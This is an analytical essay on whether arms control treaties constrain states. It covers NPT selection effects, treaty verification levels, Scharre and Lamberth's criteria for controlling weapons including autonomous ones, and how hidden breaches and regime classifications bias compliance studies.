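The selection problem is especially serious for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since most members have never wanted a bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes two other kinds of member. Some governments wanted a bomb but joined under pressure from allies or to get civilian technology, and then found that inspections and the threat of sanctions made a weapons programme too risky. In other countries, leaders with nuclear ambitions inherited a treaty their predecessors had signed. They could leave, but expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. The treaty would constrain both kinds of member, but from outside they might look like governments that never wanted a bomb.

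Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these cases in a 2016 study. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then paired observations of members with observations of non-members that were alike in this and other respects. From the matched sample, they estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in any year and a member a 1.14% chance.

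The matching behind the nearly sixfold difference could account only for what researchers can measure. Two countries might look identical in the data even though one had a leader who secretly wanted a bomb and avoided the treaty for that reason. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer yet but doubts that statistics can ever fully answer the question. Of 13 earlier quantitative studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

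In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), Kaplow also judges the wider system of nuclear controls a surprising success. By contrast, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the hostile political goals of America's adversaries, rather than arms control agreements, determine how they arm. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is evidence against a general version of that claim, but it averages over many countries, most of them not hostile to the United States. It also cannot separate the effect of the promise from the effects of the inspectors, civilian technology and sanctions that came with it.

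### Inspections, expiry dates and membership

The Berkeley dissertation *Governing Insecurity* introduces a dataset for testing whether compliance with arms agreements depends on their type, membership, verification rules or whether they have an expiry date. The dissertation describes wide variation in both design and compliance that existing theories do not explain.

Such comparisons also have a selection problem. Governments demand strict inspections mainly when they expect cheating, and inspectors uncover violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. Treaties with inspectors may therefore have more known violations than treaties without them, even if the inspectors prevented many others. A simple comparison could make inspections look useless or even harmful.

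Wan and colleagues sorted their 128 treaties, from a database at Uppsala University, into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, outsiders can verify what a government does. At the second, governments report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40% of the treaties, has no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

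These figures show what governments agreed to, but don't measure whether they complied. Armies seem to have kept to the ban on blinding lasers, for example, without any inspectors. The increase in verified agreements in the 1990s supports Gray's view that agreement follows an easing of political tensions, although the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1987 to inspections at each other's missile factories.

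Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. The record contains clearer evidence of vulnerability than of trust. Wan and colleagues also write that the most durable verification systems arose when adversaries feared cheating that they had no other way to detect. If so, distrust would give governments a reason to want inspectors.

### Criteria that leave out the leader

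In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth review attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They argue that success depends on whether governments want a limit and whether they can make it work, which requires four practical conditions. Governments' desire for a limit depends on how useful the weapon is compared with how horrible it seems, including the danger of it destabilising relations between states. The last column of the table lists where a leader's character might still make a difference.

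| Criterion | Control is easier when | Where character might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | The weapon gives no decisive advantage | A principled leader might give up a more useful weapon |
| Horribleness | The weapon seems cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising | Cruelty may not trouble an unscrupulous leader, but instability may |
| Clarity | The rule is simple, such as "no gas" | An unscrupulous leader will look for gaps |
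| Capacity to comply | Forces can follow the rule in combat | Hardly at all |
| Verification | Others can see a breach | A leader without scruples needs closer watching |
| Number of states | Few have to agree | Hardly at all |

Scharre and Lamberth's criteria include neither character nor type of government. They accept that a state's own norms can restrain it, but put more weight on its fear that an enemy will respond in kind. They find that an agreement's legal status has made little or no difference to its success.

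Hitler's early restraint in bombing British cities shows why both reciprocity and the capacity to comply matter. His aircraft had already bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, whose defenders could not respond in kind, but he held back from British cities because he feared retaliation. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain responded by bombing Berlin, and Hitler retaliated with the Blitz. Fear had restrained a leader without scruples, but a navigation error set off the exchange that ended his restraint. A limit on autonomous weapons could fail in the same way if a software fault caused one side to breach it.

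*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of Lamberth and Scharre's argument, cites a study by James Morrow of how armies followed the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare." Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after an opponent had broken a treaty, because institutions at home held them to it.

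The criteria help explain why governments gave up blinding lasers but kept nuclear weapons. They are less reliable for prediction, because Scharre and Lamberth derived them from the history they explain. Nobody can precisely rate a new weapon's usefulness or horribleness in advance, and people often judge both differently after a war.

### Breaches that never enter the data

All studies of compliance rely on discovered breaches, and closed governments can hide more of theirs. Suppose democracies and autocracies each break 20% of their agreements, but outsiders discover 90% of the democracies' breaches and only 50% of the autocracies'. The data will then show democracies breaking 18% and autocracies 10%. Chyzh found some autocracies about as reliable as democracies, but concealment could have hidden a real difference. It would not easily explain why she found bosses less reliable, since many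 of them run very secretive states.

Researchers also have to reduce complicated behaviour to a few categories. Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons but kept an undeclared reserve, which a dataset with only the categories "complied" and "violated" would record as a violation. Disputed dates also affect the coding, since a researcher who believes that Iran ended its nuclear weapons work in 2003 will code the following years differently from one who believes it continued. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so reclassifying a few cases can change a study's conclusion.

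Researchers who cannot observe hidden violations can instead ask officials what they would do. Schmid, in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, proposes to show 2,000 senior officials in ten countries, both democracies and autocracies, invented treaties that vary in subject, enforcement and how well other states comply. This would reveal which features make officials favour compliance, but less about secret weapons programmes, because few of these officials would have any say in one and those in autocracies may be afraid to answer honestly.

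The regime categories are also disputed. Joseph Wright, writing in the same collection as Tokhi, objects that a common classification puts each regime into a single category for its whole existence. He proposes measures built from 25 variables that can change from year to year. The difference matters for China, where Xi Jinping has concentrated power and the legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2018. A researcher using a dataset that labels China a party regime throughout would miss this change and expect China to keep its agreements about as well as a democracy. If Xi now counts as a boss, Chyzh's results would imply that China will sign more readily and comply less.
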